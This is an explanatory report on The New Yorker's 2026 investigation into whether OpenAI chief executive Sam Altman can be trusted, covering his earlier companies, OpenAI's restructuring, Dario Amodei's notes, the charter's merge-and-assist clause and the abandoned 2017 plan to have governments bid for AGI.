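# The New Yorker's 2026 Investigation into Sam Altman's Trustworthiness

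## The article, its subject and the company he runs

On April 6, 2026, The New Yorker published "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?", an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz into the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Farrow, a contributing writer at the magazine, exposed Harvey Weinstein's sexual misconduct in 2017, according to Katie Couric Media's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman and the Fight Over AI's Future*. Marantz has worked there since 2011 and wrote *Antisocial* (2019), a book about online extremists, according to PEN America's biography *Andrew Marantz*. Klonick, Farrow and Marantz put the article's length at about 16,000 words in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (2026), a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare. The article's web address indicates that it appeared in the magazine's April 13 issue.

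The headline asks about Sam Altman's honesty, and the two writers found no decisive proof in a year and a half of reporting. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, a radio interview with the magazine's editor, David Remnick, Marantz said people in Silicon Valley had wondered for years what Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had seen that turned him against Altman in 2023. "There is not one smoking gun," Marantz said. Many small episodes together persuaded Sutskever and others that Altman should not be in charge of a technology this powerful. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the article's phrase for the internal documents, "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations." Some of OpenAI's directors read those documents as proof that they could not trust him in the job.

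The episodes vary widely in seriousness. Colleagues remembered Altman apparently claiming to be a champion ping-pong player but turning out to be one of the worst in the office; Altman says this was probably a joke. Others accuse him of concealing some of his financial interests and of misleading directors and executives about the safety testing that a product required. Farrow told Remnick that he had never worked on a story quite like it. He said there was no bright line, yet almost everyone who dealt with Altman talked about the same thing afterwards.

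The article is hard to judge because its case does not depend on any single episode, so disproving one would not refute it. Altman also disputes or does not recall several of the episodes, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* pointed out. Farrow does not think of Altman as a villain. He believes that Altman often means what he says when he says it, and that Altman's own explanation, a dislike of conflict, is very likely true. *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026), a long commentary on the technology blog Daring Fireball, says the article reaches no firm conclusion about whether Altman is generally honest, but its writer has no doubt that Altman lacks great integrity.

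### Altman before OpenAI

Altman founded Loopt, a location-based social network, in 2005 and was in the first class of Y Combinator, an accelerator that funds and coaches start-ups. He later became Y Combinator's president. *Sam Altman's polarizing past hints at OpenAI board's reason for firing him*, a November 2023 Washington Post report reprinted by Gulf News, describes him as an unparalleled fundraiser and a consummate negotiator whose supporters included the former Google chairman Eric Schmidt and the Airbnb chief executive Brian Chesky.

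Farrow and Marantz report that employees and partners at Altman's earlier companies repeatedly tried to push him out, according to Tech Brew's summary. *Altman's knack for dodging bullets* (Seetharaman, 2023) had already said that he lost the confidence of several top leaders in all three organizations he had directed, and rebounded each time. In 2024 Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, attributed his troubles at both Loopt and Y Combinator to "deceptive and chaotic behavior," Benzinga reported. The article added a warning from Aaron Swartz, a programmer in that first Y Combinator class, who told friends not long before his death in 2013 that Altman "can never be trusted." Friends passed on the remark with no incident attached, so it is better evidence of Altman's early reputation than of anything he did.

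Altman's departure from Y Combinator is contested. In passages that Daring Fireball reproduces, Farrow and Marantz write that by 2018 several partners were frustrated enough with Altman to complain to Paul Graham, a founder of the firm. Graham and Jessica Livingston, his wife and co-founder, then had a frank conversation with Altman. Altman told some partners that he would resign as president and become chairman instead, and in May 2019 a company blog post carried the note "Sam is transitioning to Chairman of YC." A few months later the note read that he had stepped away from any formal position, and after that it was removed. A filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, still listed him as chairman in 2021, which Altman says he did not know until much later. The reporters also write that Graham once told colleagues, "Sam had been lying to us all the time."

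Altman has maintained in public and in depositions that Y Combinator never fired him, and he told the reporters that he did not resist leaving. Graham supports him, saying that Altman was running both organizations when OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary with Altman as its chief executive, and that Livingston then told him to choose between them. If Altman had found someone else to run OpenAI, Graham says, Y Combinator's founders would have been happy to keep him. As for the remark about lying, Graham recalled that after Altman resigned, he told an unhappy partner that Altman had described all the partners as happy and so was "either out of touch or lying to us." He added that later presidents made the same mistake.

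Graham is the best witness to whether he removed anyone, so his denial is strong evidence against the word "fired," but it does less to defend Altman's reputation. Graham grants that some partners were unhappy and that Altman told the founders otherwise. He also told the magazine that the founders had no legal power to fire people and could only "apply moral pressure," a phrase that doesn't fit well with offering Altman a choice between two jobs. Daring Fireball pointed out that Graham posted about the article for a week without ever writing that Altman is honest.

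### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself that December as a nonprofit research company, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." Altman and Elon Musk were its co-chairs, and they and other funders committed $1 billion. The founders argued that nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive or how much damage it might do if people built or used it badly, so there should be a leading laboratory that would put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. OpenAI aims to build what it calls artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which is AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Marantz compares a chatbot, which helps to write emails, with an AGI, which would also discover drugs and break new ground in physics.

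OpenAI operated purely as a nonprofit for a little over three years. By March 2019 its founders had concluded that the strongest systems need the most computing power and that they would have to invest billions of dollars. OpenAI therefore set up OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). Investors could earn returns up to a cap, and everything above it belonged to the nonprofit. For first-round investors, the cap was 100 times their investment. TechCrunch calculated at the time that a $10 million investment would reach the cap after returning $1 billion.

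A cap that high has little effect unless the company becomes enormously successful, which the founders expected. Control by the nonprofit's board was a stronger protection. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and only those without one could vote when the investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Investors and employees also signed documents, with the important terms in big purple boxes, accepting that OpenAI's charter came first even if they lost everything they had put in.

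The next change came on October 28, 2025. After nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, as Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, announced in his role as the board's chair, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. Such a company has to advance a stated mission and consider the interests of people other than its shareholders. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI's *Our structure* sets out the ownership at closing:

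| Holder | Share of the company |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26%, then worth about $130 billion |
| Microsoft | roughly 27% |
| Current and former employees, other investors | 47% |

The profit cap is gone, and every holder now owns ordinary stock that gains value along with the company. The Foundation also has a warrant, which gives it the right to receive more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Microsoft kept its access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake* (2025).

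Farrow told Remnick that the result is functionally a for-profit institution in which the nonprofit, once central, has a minority stake. Taylor says the nonprofit remains in control. On paper Taylor is right, because the Foundation has special voting rights, separate from its 26 percent stake, that let it alone appoint the company's directors and replace them at any time. But the two boards have mostly the same members. Under the 2025 arrangement, every Foundation director, including Altman, also sits on the company's board, except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and attends as a non-voting observer. A second Foundation director was to give up a company seat within a year.

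### Why directors could dismiss him, and why character mattered

OpenAI's directors did not answer to shareholders, who would have had little reason to remove the man behind ChatGPT in 2023. Fortune (2023) quoted the charter, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity," and reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, learned of Altman's dismissal a minute before the public did. In its November 17 announcement, OpenAI (2023) said that most of the board's members were independent and that the independent directors held no equity. They were a majority only because Altman and the chairman, Greg Brockman, were no longer on the board. With those two, three of the six members were insiders, so the outside directors needed the support of one insider to outvote the others, and Sutskever sided with them.

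Altman had praised this arrangement a few months earlier. When the Bloomberg journalist Emily Chang asked why people should trust him, he answered, "You shouldn't," according to Analytics India Magazine. Fast Company Middle East reports that he also said no one person should be trusted with this and that he held no shares with extra votes. He added, "The board can fire me. I think that's important." The board fired him that November, and he was back within days. At Davos in January 2024, he acknowledged that the directors had done what he said they could do, Fortune (2024) reported.

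The founders wanted such a check because they thought the AI they were building could be dangerous. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman emailed Musk to propose a Manhattan Project for AI. The comparison reflected a fear about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people want it to. Altman wrote in a blog post from that period that an advanced system would not need to be malevolent to kill people. It could do so by accident if its goals conflicted with human interests. Marantz and Farrow said in the WNYC Studios interview that he told researchers he was as scared as they were, and offered them a nonprofit that would slow down for safety, whereas Google would race. Sutskever turned down $6 million a year from Google to join OpenAI.

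Altman's character was part of that offer. According to Marantz, he went to great lengths to persuade people that they could trust him to build the technology without killing everyone. A chief executive who recruits people on those terms has little reason to complain when they hold him to them. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, Marcus asked whether anyone would want Altman alone to decide on the release of a future OpenAI model if it made a massive bioweapon or cyberattack possible.

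Many people in the industry would judge AI executives by the same standard as other executives. Farrow thinks this question was still open in 2023 and that the board's failure largely settled it in favour of the ordinary standard. Altman has critics even by that standard. They consider him a dysfunctional manager rather than a threat to humanity, because the head of such an important company cannot keep giving people conflicting accounts.

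### The other people in the story

- Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's first research director, later its chief scientist and a member of its board. He compiled the memos about Altman that other directors read in autumn 2023.
- Dario Amodei led safety work at OpenAI, kept private notes on its leaders, and now runs a rival company, Anthropic.
- Mira Murati was chief technology officer in 2023, and the board made her interim chief executive when it removed Altman.
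- Greg Brockman, formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, helped found OpenAI, chaired its board until November 2023 and is its president.
- Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was an independent director at the time of the firing.
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, was another, and had been on the board since at least March 2019.
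- Elon Musk left the board in February 2018. He now runs a competitor, xAI, and was suing Altman and OpenAI over the move away from the nonprofit when the article appeared.

Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, is the only outside director who was on the board in 2019, in November 2023 and after the 2025 restructuring.

### What was at stake in April 2026

Six days before the article came out, OpenAI (2026) closed a funding round of $122 billion, which Marantz called the biggest in history. The round valued the company at $852 billion, including the new money. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT and revenue of $2 billion a month. Marantz said that he and Farrow had to keep raising the figure while the piece was in production, and that as far as they could tell the company was still losing money, much of it on data centers.

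Most of the round came from three technology companies. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). But $35 billion of Amazon's money, more than a quarter of the whole round, would arrive only if OpenAI went public or reached a technological milestone. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Turns to Wachtell for Latest Fundraising Round* (2026) described an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of the company's shares to the public, as possible later that year. Klonick and colleagues cited an estimate of $1 trillion for it.

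An offering of that size would add public shareholders to the people who depend on what Altman and OpenAI's other executives tell them, whatever those shareholders think about AGI. Klonick's podcast discussed potential fraud alongside safety and national security. OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for the offering in June, ABC News reported in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). By mid-September it had ruled out going public in 2026, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026).

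## Dario Amodei's notes and the clause about helping a safer rival

Several years before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Dario Amodei was keeping notes on him. Amodei joined OpenAI from Google in 2016 and rose to vice president of research. He left at the end of 2020 and, with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The New Yorker used more than 200 pages of his notes, according to Tech Brew. Their best-known sentence is "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire* misquotes it in its headline as "The problem is Sam Altman."

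Dario Amodei quit OpenAI, so his verdict on Altman is not worth much without the events behind it. The AI blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes at length the article's account of two of them: an allegedly broken promise about OpenAI's charter during the 2019 Microsoft deal, and a confrontation in which Altman accused the Amodeis of plotting against him. Court exhibits bear on the Microsoft deal, but there is little evidence about the confrontation beyond what people remember or wrote down.

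### A promise to stop competing

OpenAI adopted its charter in 2018. Its leaders worried that the last stretch of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions." They therefore included a merge-and-assist clause, which committed OpenAI to "stop competing with and start assisting" any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did.

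Suppose two laboratories are a few months apart. Each has a reason to skip tests, even if its staff would much rather be careful, because the other may get there first while it is testing. If the laboratory that is behind drops out and lends its researchers and computers to the leader, the leader has time to test.

This was a radical promise for an organization to make, because OpenAI was offering to stop competing just when winning would be worth the most. Investors could lose their money because a competitor did well and behaved responsibly. The rival would only have to be safety-minded and closer to the goal, not safer than OpenAI.

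The commitment was also loose. OpenAI left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements" and described only a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years." Its own leaders would have to decide whether a rival shared their values and had reached that threshold, even though saying yes would mean they had to stop competing. The clause therefore depended on whether the people running OpenAI would keep their word.

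### The Microsoft deal of 2019

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI's new capped-profit company. A federal judge's order in Musk's lawsuit, *Elon Musk, et al., Plaintiffs, v. Samuel Altman, et al., Defendants* (FindLaw), describes the terms. Microsoft could receive up to $20 billion in profits. It became the exclusive supplier of cloud computing to both the company and the nonprofit, and it had the exclusive right to commercialize one of OpenAI's models for one year.

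According to the passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands while the deal was being prepared. The first was to keep the merge-and-assist clause, and Altman agreed to it. In June, shortly before the deal closed, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block any OpenAI merger. When he raised it, Altman denied that it existed. Amodei pointed to the text and read it aloud, and eventually made another colleague tell Altman directly that it was there. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled.

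Altman told the magazine that he does not remember this.

Court exhibits support Amodei on the contract. GeekWire went through more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit and found an internal OpenAI memo, dated June 2019, on Microsoft's approval rights over "Major Decisions," which included any merger. These decisions needed the consent of a majority of the limited partners, who were the investors in the capped-profit company, with votes weighted by how much money each had contributed. Microsoft had contributed 85 percent, so the others, with about $180 million among them, could not outvote it. Musk's side selected the exhibits to help his case, so they may leave out documents that would help Altman, but that is no reason to doubt the memo's contents.

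GeekWire describes no evidence about the conversation itself. If it went as Amodei says, Altman denied the existence of a term that someone at his own company put in a memo that same month. An innocent explanation is that large investors often ask for a veto over mergers, and a chief executive in the middle of a complicated negotiation might not have connected a routine protection for Microsoft with a sentence in the charter. That would explain a first denial, but it explains less well why, in Amodei's account, Altman needed a second colleague to tell him what the text in front of him contained.

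Amodei's "eighty per cent" is hard to derive from the charter, though. The promise takes up a few sentences under one of four headings and does not contain the word "merger". OpenAI could have stopped training competing models and lent its researchers to a rival without merging with it, and a veto over mergers would not obviously have prevented that. The figure makes sense only if Amodei thought most of the charter's value lay in this promise, which he probably did, since he had put it at the top of his list.

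Microsoft's approval rights mattered on a separate issue in 2025, when OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that the rights covered the change, GeekWire reported.

There is also a dispute about how Holden Karnofsky, an OpenAI director and Daniela Amodei's husband, voted on the creation of the capped-profit company. He thought the plan severely undervalued the nonprofit, and he voted against it, according to notes from the time that the article cites. A lawyer for the board then warned that a dissent "might be a flag to investigate further," and the minutes record an abstention, apparently without Karnofsky's consent. OpenAI replied that several employees remember him abstaining, and it produced the minutes. The minutes don't settle much, because the accusation is that somebody recorded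 the vote wrongly.

OpenAI continued to cite the merge-and-assist clause in public. Its 2023 post *Planning for AGI and beyond* mentions the clause as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. By then, Microsoft had held its power over mergers for more than three years. Readers who didn't know this would have thought the safeguard was stronger than it was.

Farrow and Marantz suggest that the time to act on the clause arguably came in June 2025, when Altman wrote of superintelligence that "the takeoff has started." The argument is weak, because the clause depends on a particular rival getting close to AGI before OpenAI does, and Altman was writing about the technology in general.

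Twenty days after the article came out, Altman (2026) published *Our principles*, a new statement of what guides OpenAI. He expects periods in which the company will have to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, compared the statement with the charter and found that it doesn't mention stepping aside for anyone. She concluded that OpenAI will no longer do so. That may be right in practice, but Altman did not withdraw the charter, and OpenAI kept it on its website. Altman promised to be transparent about when, how and why the company's operating principles change, but he gave no reason for leaving out the old promise.

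### The accusation against the Amodeis

Relations between Altman and the Amodeis got worse after the Microsoft deal. Some months later, according to Dario's notes, Altman called a meeting with him and Daniela, who worked on safety and policy, and accused them of plotting a coup. He said he had this on "good authority" from a senior executive at the company. Daniela "lost it," Dario wrote, and fetched the executive, who denied it. Altman then denied having made the claim himself, according to a person the article describes as briefed on the exchange. He said, "I didn't even say that," and Daniela replied, "You just said that."

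Altman told the magazine that this was not quite his recollection, and that he had accused the two only of "political behavior." The accounts differ on how serious the accusation was and whether he disowned it a minute later.

The Wall Street Journal had reported the same scene shortly before, in an article by Berber Jin and Keach Hagey, who wrote the Altman biography *The Optimist* (2025). The article, which To Vima republished, places the meeting in a conference room a few months after November 2019 and says Altman accused the siblings of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him. That is a much more ordinary accusation than plotting a coup, and fairly close to Altman's "political behavior." As in the notes, the executive said she had no idea what Altman was talking about, Altman denied having said it, and the Amodeis began shouting at him.

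The two articles agree, but they may share sources. Hagey and Jin interviewed current and former employees of both companies and people close to the leaders, some of whom may also have talked to The New Yorker. The part of the story most damaging to Altman has the weakest sourcing, because someone "briefed on" an exchange has usually heard about it from others. In an interview with WNYC Studios, however, Farrow attributed the account to someone who was there, which would make it better evidence.

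The executive's denial also doesn't prove that Altman invented his source. She may have told him nothing, or she may have complained about the Amodeis in private and backed away when an angry Daniela called her into the room. If Altman did deny his own words in front of the people who had just heard them, that would be more telling than the accusation and would resemble his denial over Microsoft's contract. Both stories come largely from the Amodeis' side.

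### The quarrels behind the departure

Hagey and Jin describe a longer feud in which principle and injured pride are hard to separate. In 2017 Musk asked for a list of every employee's contributions, and 10 to 20 percent of the staff of about 60 lost their jobs. Amodei thought the firings were needlessly cruel. He also considered quitting over an early proposal to sell AGI to governments.

When Musk left in early 2018, Amodei agreed to stay on the condition that Brockman and Sutskever not be in charge, and Altman accepted. Amodei later learned from a remark by Brockman that Altman had told both men they could fire him if they thought he was doing a bad job. Amodei had some reason to feel cheated, since a chief executive is hardly independent of two colleagues who can dismiss him, though the two promises do not strictly contradict each other.

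This episode is better supported than the conference-room one. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever all confirmed to The New Yorker that their pact existed. Altman disputed the magazine's description of the pact as a trade for the top job. Brockman said that it was informal, that Altman had proposed it himself, and that he and Sutskever had objected. Altman's promise to Amodei is less well supported because it rests on what people told Hagey and Jin.

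The article portrays Amodei as a participant in the infighting as well as an injured party. The researcher Alec Radford had laid the groundwork for GPT, the series of language models that later powered ChatGPT, and Brockman wanted to join the work. Amodei, then research director, wanted to keep him out, while Altman lobbied on Brockman's behalf. Daniela, who led the project with Radford, offered to step down rather than let Brockman join. At a staff meeting, Dario listed his objections, including that Radford did not want to work with Brockman. Radford was mortified that his preferences were being used in a fight between executives.

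Amodei also felt that Altman played down his role, and he was annoyed that Brockman discussed the charter on a podcast after contributing less to it than Amodei had. In 2018 he was angry to learn that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama and had not told Amodei. In 2019 he asked for a promotion to vice president of research and got it. In an email to the board that November, Altman wrote that Amodei would get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever, and that he had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in."

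That promotion came about five months after Amodei found the Microsoft provision. He believed that Altman had betrayed most of the charter, yet he then asked for a bigger job under him. He may have thought he could do more good from inside the company, as many people in his position do, but the request slightly weakens the idea that the Microsoft deal was the breaking point.

By March 2020, things were bad enough that Altman asked the executives to write reviews of one another. Brockman accused Daniela of creating bureaucratic processes to get her way, and Altman, who saw the review beforehand, called it "tough but fair." Daniela rebutted it point by point. The argument became so heated that Brockman offered to withdraw the review.

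Late that year, a group gathered around Dario Amodei to start a new company. Altman went to his house to ask him to stay. Amodei answered that to stay, he would have to report directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman. In his last weeks at OpenAI, he wrote a memo contrasting companies that do good by selling products with companies that do safety research and deal with the dangers of AGI. He thought the ideal was 75 percent public good and 25 percent market. Digital Today reported that nine employees left along with the Amodeis.

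Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) uses harsher language about Altman. *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) reports that in Hao's book the siblings described his tactics as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse." These terms describe how it felt to work for him and are hard to check. Hagey and Jin spread the blame more widely, and in their account Amodei fought with Brockman at least as much as with Altman.

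Hao's book also complicates the picture of Amodei as the cautious one. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes its writer's surprise at how large a part Amodei played in scaling up GPT, since the writer had long seen him as a safety researcher. The writer considers that work instrumental in the boom that followed ChatGPT, which would mean that Amodei did a great deal to start the race even though he was the one who most wanted a promise to stop racing.

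### Amodei as a witness

Amodei wrote the notes while he was still at OpenAI and had no rival company to promote. That gives them considerable weight against Altman's recollections, which reporters asked him for about six years later. It is quite possible to forget an argument over a contract in that time. But the notes record only one side of a feud. People record the insults they receive more faithfully than the ones they give, and Farrow and Marantz chose a few sentences from a very large collection of notes.

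Sutskever's agreement helps Amodei's case because it is hard to see the two men's documents as the work of one faction. According to the article, they were never close friends but came to similar conclusions about Altman, Sutskever in the memos he compiled in 2023. They had not been allies either, since in 2018 Amodei would stay only if Sutskever was not in charge.

Amodei has much more to gain from Altman's bad reputation now. He has built Anthropic's brand around being safer than its competitors, and according to Hagey and Jin, the company's internal term for this is the "healthy alternative." During the Pentagon dispute of early 2026, he called OpenAI "mendacious" in a message to staff and described behavior he had "seen often from Sam Altman." He has compared the lawsuit between Altman and Musk to the fight between Hitler and Stalin. Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from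 Microsoft* (2026) reported that a week after the New Yorker article appeared, an OpenAI executive accused Anthropic in a memo of building its story on fear and restriction. Fortune's *Anthropic* page for November 2026 has a photograph of Amodei at Nasdaq during his company's IPO.

Palazzolo reports in *Anthropic Goes It Alone* that after the 2023 firing, OpenAI's board approached Amodei about merging with Anthropic, hoping he would replace Altman. Sutskever later testified that Anthropic at first showed "excitement" about a merger, Drew reports in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*, but the idea did not get far. None of this can have influenced notes that Amodei wrote before he left OpenAI in 2020, though it could influence what he says today. His line about eighty percent of the charter may be hindsight, since the New Yorker article introduces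 it with the word "recalled."

Soon after the article came out, Amodei discussed his departure from OpenAI in an interview with Emily Chang. They spoke at Anthropic's headquarters on April 30, according to a photo caption in Egypt Independent, and Bloomberg released the conversation in June as Chang's *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). When Chang asked what had really happened, Amodei said that he and OpenAI had disagreed about safety but that this alone was "not sufficient to leave," because people at Anthropic disagree with him too. He said that seeing "disturbing patterns of behavior, dishonesty" made it very hard to stay. His answer did not name Altman or mention the notes or how they became public.

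## The idea of having governments bid against each other

The early proposal to sell AGI to governments, which made Dario Amodei consider quitting, was almost certainly what people at OpenAI called the "countries plan." Landymore dates it to 2017 in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*. OpenAI was still a small nonprofit then and had nothing resembling AGI to sell. Its leaders were trying to work out what they would do with AGI if they built it, and how to pay for building it.

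### From arms control to fundraising

In Crooked Media's *Sam Altman's Big Little Lies* (2026), a podcast interview that StationLM transcribed, Marantz said OpenAI had hired someone whose entire job was to plan how AGI could benefit humanity. The discussion started from the model of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. Page Hedley, OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, presented ways to avoid a global AI arms race, including an international body through which countries would cooperate on safety.

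Greg Brockman proposed roughly the opposite, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*, which quotes the New Yorker article. He suggested making money by setting rival states such as China and Russia against each other, "perhaps by starting a bidding war among them." Hedley understood Brockman's reasoning to be "It worked for nuclear weapons, why not AI?" Aghast, Hedley told the magazine that nobody disputed the premise: they were talking about what might be the most destructive technology ever invented, and "what if we sold it to Putin?"

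Hedley hoped his colleagues would take the idea no further than brainstorming. In a passage that thezvi quotes, the reporters cite several people involved and documents from the time to show that OpenAI's executives instead grew more excited about it. Someone presented the plan at a company meeting, where a junior researcher remembers thinking, "This is completely fucking insane." Executives also discussed it with at least one potential donor. OpenAI abandoned the plan after several employees talked about quitting.

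It isn't clear how long OpenAI took to drop the plan. Landymore writes that it did so months later, but the article says "later that month." The article is the better guide, though it seems to count from the conversation with the donor, so the plan may have lasted more than a month. Both Landymore and Farrow also say that employees threatened to quit, whereas the article says they "talked about" it, which they could have done without telling their bosses.

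### Why governments might have paid

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, said Brockman's goal was to set up "a prisoner's dilemma, where all of the nations need to give us funding." He said this "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous." In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but if both act selfishly, both end up worse off than if neither had.

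Suppose OpenAI asks two governments, A and B, for 3 units of money each. If only one pays, it gets AGI, which is worth 4 to it, and the other loses 6 because only its rival has AGI. If both pay, neither gets ahead and each has spent 3. Each cell gives A's result and then B's.

| | B pays | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A pays | −3, −3 | +1, −6 |
| A refuses | −6, +1 | 0, 0 |

If A expects B to pay, A loses 3 by paying and 6 by refusing. If A expects B to refuse, A gains 1 by paying and nothing by refusing. So A pays in either case. B reasons the same way, so both pay and OpenAI collects 6. Both governments would prefer the bottom right corner, where neither pays, but neither will risk refusing while the other might pay.

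The economists Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti had studied this kind of sale two decades earlier in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (1996). In their model, a seller has one object that each buyer fears another buyer will get. They found that the seller can extract money even from buyers who get nothing, and earns most by keeping the object if the fear is large enough compared with the value of owning it.

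The numbers in the table are an example. If OpenAI sold AGI to A, it could charge A up to 10: 4 for having AGI and 6 for keeping it away from B. It could get nothing from B, because B would already have suffered the loss it feared. But OpenAI could instead keep AGI and threaten that if only one government paid, that government would get it. It could then charge each of them just under 6, or nearly 12 altogether. The price for a lone payer would have to be a little under 4, so that paying would make sense even for a government that expected its rival to refuse.

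Jehiel and colleagues took their main example from Ukraine, which had inherited 176 intercontinental missiles from the Soviet Union. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles but worried about who might get them. In 1994 Ukraine received $350 million in American economic aid and another $350 million for dismantling nuclear weapons, and Russia was believed to have cancelled about $900 million of Ukrainian debt. This gives some support to "it worked for nuclear weapons" as a claim about raising money, although there is no evidence that Brockman was thinking of Ukraine. But Ukraine took money to get rid of missiles it already had, while OpenAI would have taken money to build something that did not exist.

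This is the main reason the plan could have sped up an arms race. The table assumes that AGI already exists, so the payments only transfer money. In 2017 they would have funded research and probably brought AGI closer, leaving less time to make it safe. A government could also have spent the money on its own laboratory, an option the table leaves out. That would have appealed to any government that doubted whether a San Francisco company would treat Washington and Beijing alike. OpenAI would also have earned more if the governments feared each other more, whereas an international safety body would have needed them to trust each other. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI warned against this kind of competitive race.

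The plan might well have failed even as a way to make money. In the 1996 model, the seller can commit to its threats and the buyers cannot pay one another to stay out. If buyers can pay one another, there is usually an agreement that would leave them all better off, though a seller who anticipates it can change the terms to tempt one of them away. Governments can make such agreements. The American government could also have forbidden a nonprofit based in the United States to sell AGI to Russia, so it had little reason to fear such a sale.

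### Three different plans

People who argue about the countries plan often mean different things by it. In the WNYC Studios interview, Farrow described the most alarming version, a plot entertained at the highest levels of the company to sell AGI to "the highest international bidder." This is stronger than the wording in the article, which qualifies the bidding war with "perhaps."

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had told much the same story on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024. He said OpenAI's leaders had once planned to "fund and sell AGI" by getting Washington, Beijing and Moscow to bid against one another. He had heard this from multiple people, but it happened before he joined the company and he had not seen the memo. His sources may have later talked to The New Yorker too, but his account shows that the story was going around before Farrow and Marantz began their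 year and a half of reporting.

In Clark's version, OpenAI would collect money from several governments at once. None of them would have to end up owning AGI, and the scheme works best for OpenAI if they all pay and none gets ahead. This is less reckless than an auction, but the governments would still be paying out of fear.

Marantz said in the Crooked Media interview that Brockman denies OpenAI was ever going to auction AGI to evil world powers and says he had a more collaborative effort in mind. thezvi instead describes Brockman's defense as a claim that he was not serious. OpenAI called the magazine's description "ridiculous" and said that at most "ideas were batted around at a high level" about ways to encourage cooperation between nations. According to Farrow, the company's position is that this was one of many ideas it considered for a time.

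Some of these defenses are not very reassuring. Marantz told WNYC Studios about one defense, that OpenAI had talked about giving the technology to other countries rather than selling it. He and Farrow also heard of a version based on mutually assured destruction, in which every power would get an equivalent arsenal so that none would dare attack. When Favreau asked whether this meant giving everyone the nukes, Marantz said "Exactly." He thought people who study nuclear deterrence would find flaws in the analogy.

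The people who replied concede that the discussions took place. Marantz said everyone in the room basically agrees that some version of the plan existed, but they recall it differently. Their agreement matters because Clark now works for Anthropic and has an interest in making OpenAI look bad. Marantz said that he and Farrow applied extra scrutiny to stories that might help a competitor, but he didn't consider this one of them because it doesn't depend on a rival's word.

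The seriousness of the plan is harder to settle because the reporters have described the documents from the time without publishing them. Still, OpenAI's phrase "batted around" does not fit well with what happened, since companies don't usually take an idle idea to a donor, and researchers don't usually talk about quitting over a framework for international cooperation. Clark's version fits the known facts best because it explains the interest in donors and the staff's alarm even if no one at OpenAI had decided to sell AGI to Vladimir Putin.

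### Altman's part in it

Brockman proposed the plan, and none of these accounts describe Altman as proposing it. Altman was OpenAI's co-chair at the time and was also running Y Combinator. Farrow's phrase about the highest levels of the company probably includes him, but we can't tell from it whether he pushed the idea, liked it or merely let others pursue it.

Hedley said of the plan's end that Altman "would lose staff," and that this always seemed to matter more to Altman than the chance of causing a war between great powers. That would be damning for someone who recruited researchers by telling them he shared their fears. But this is Hedley's impression of Altman's motives, and he introduced it with "I feel like." Altman may have had several reasons to give up the plan, and the risk of losing researchers was a good one even if he also worried about war. At the least, employees who thought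 the plan was insane objected, and OpenAI's leaders backed down.

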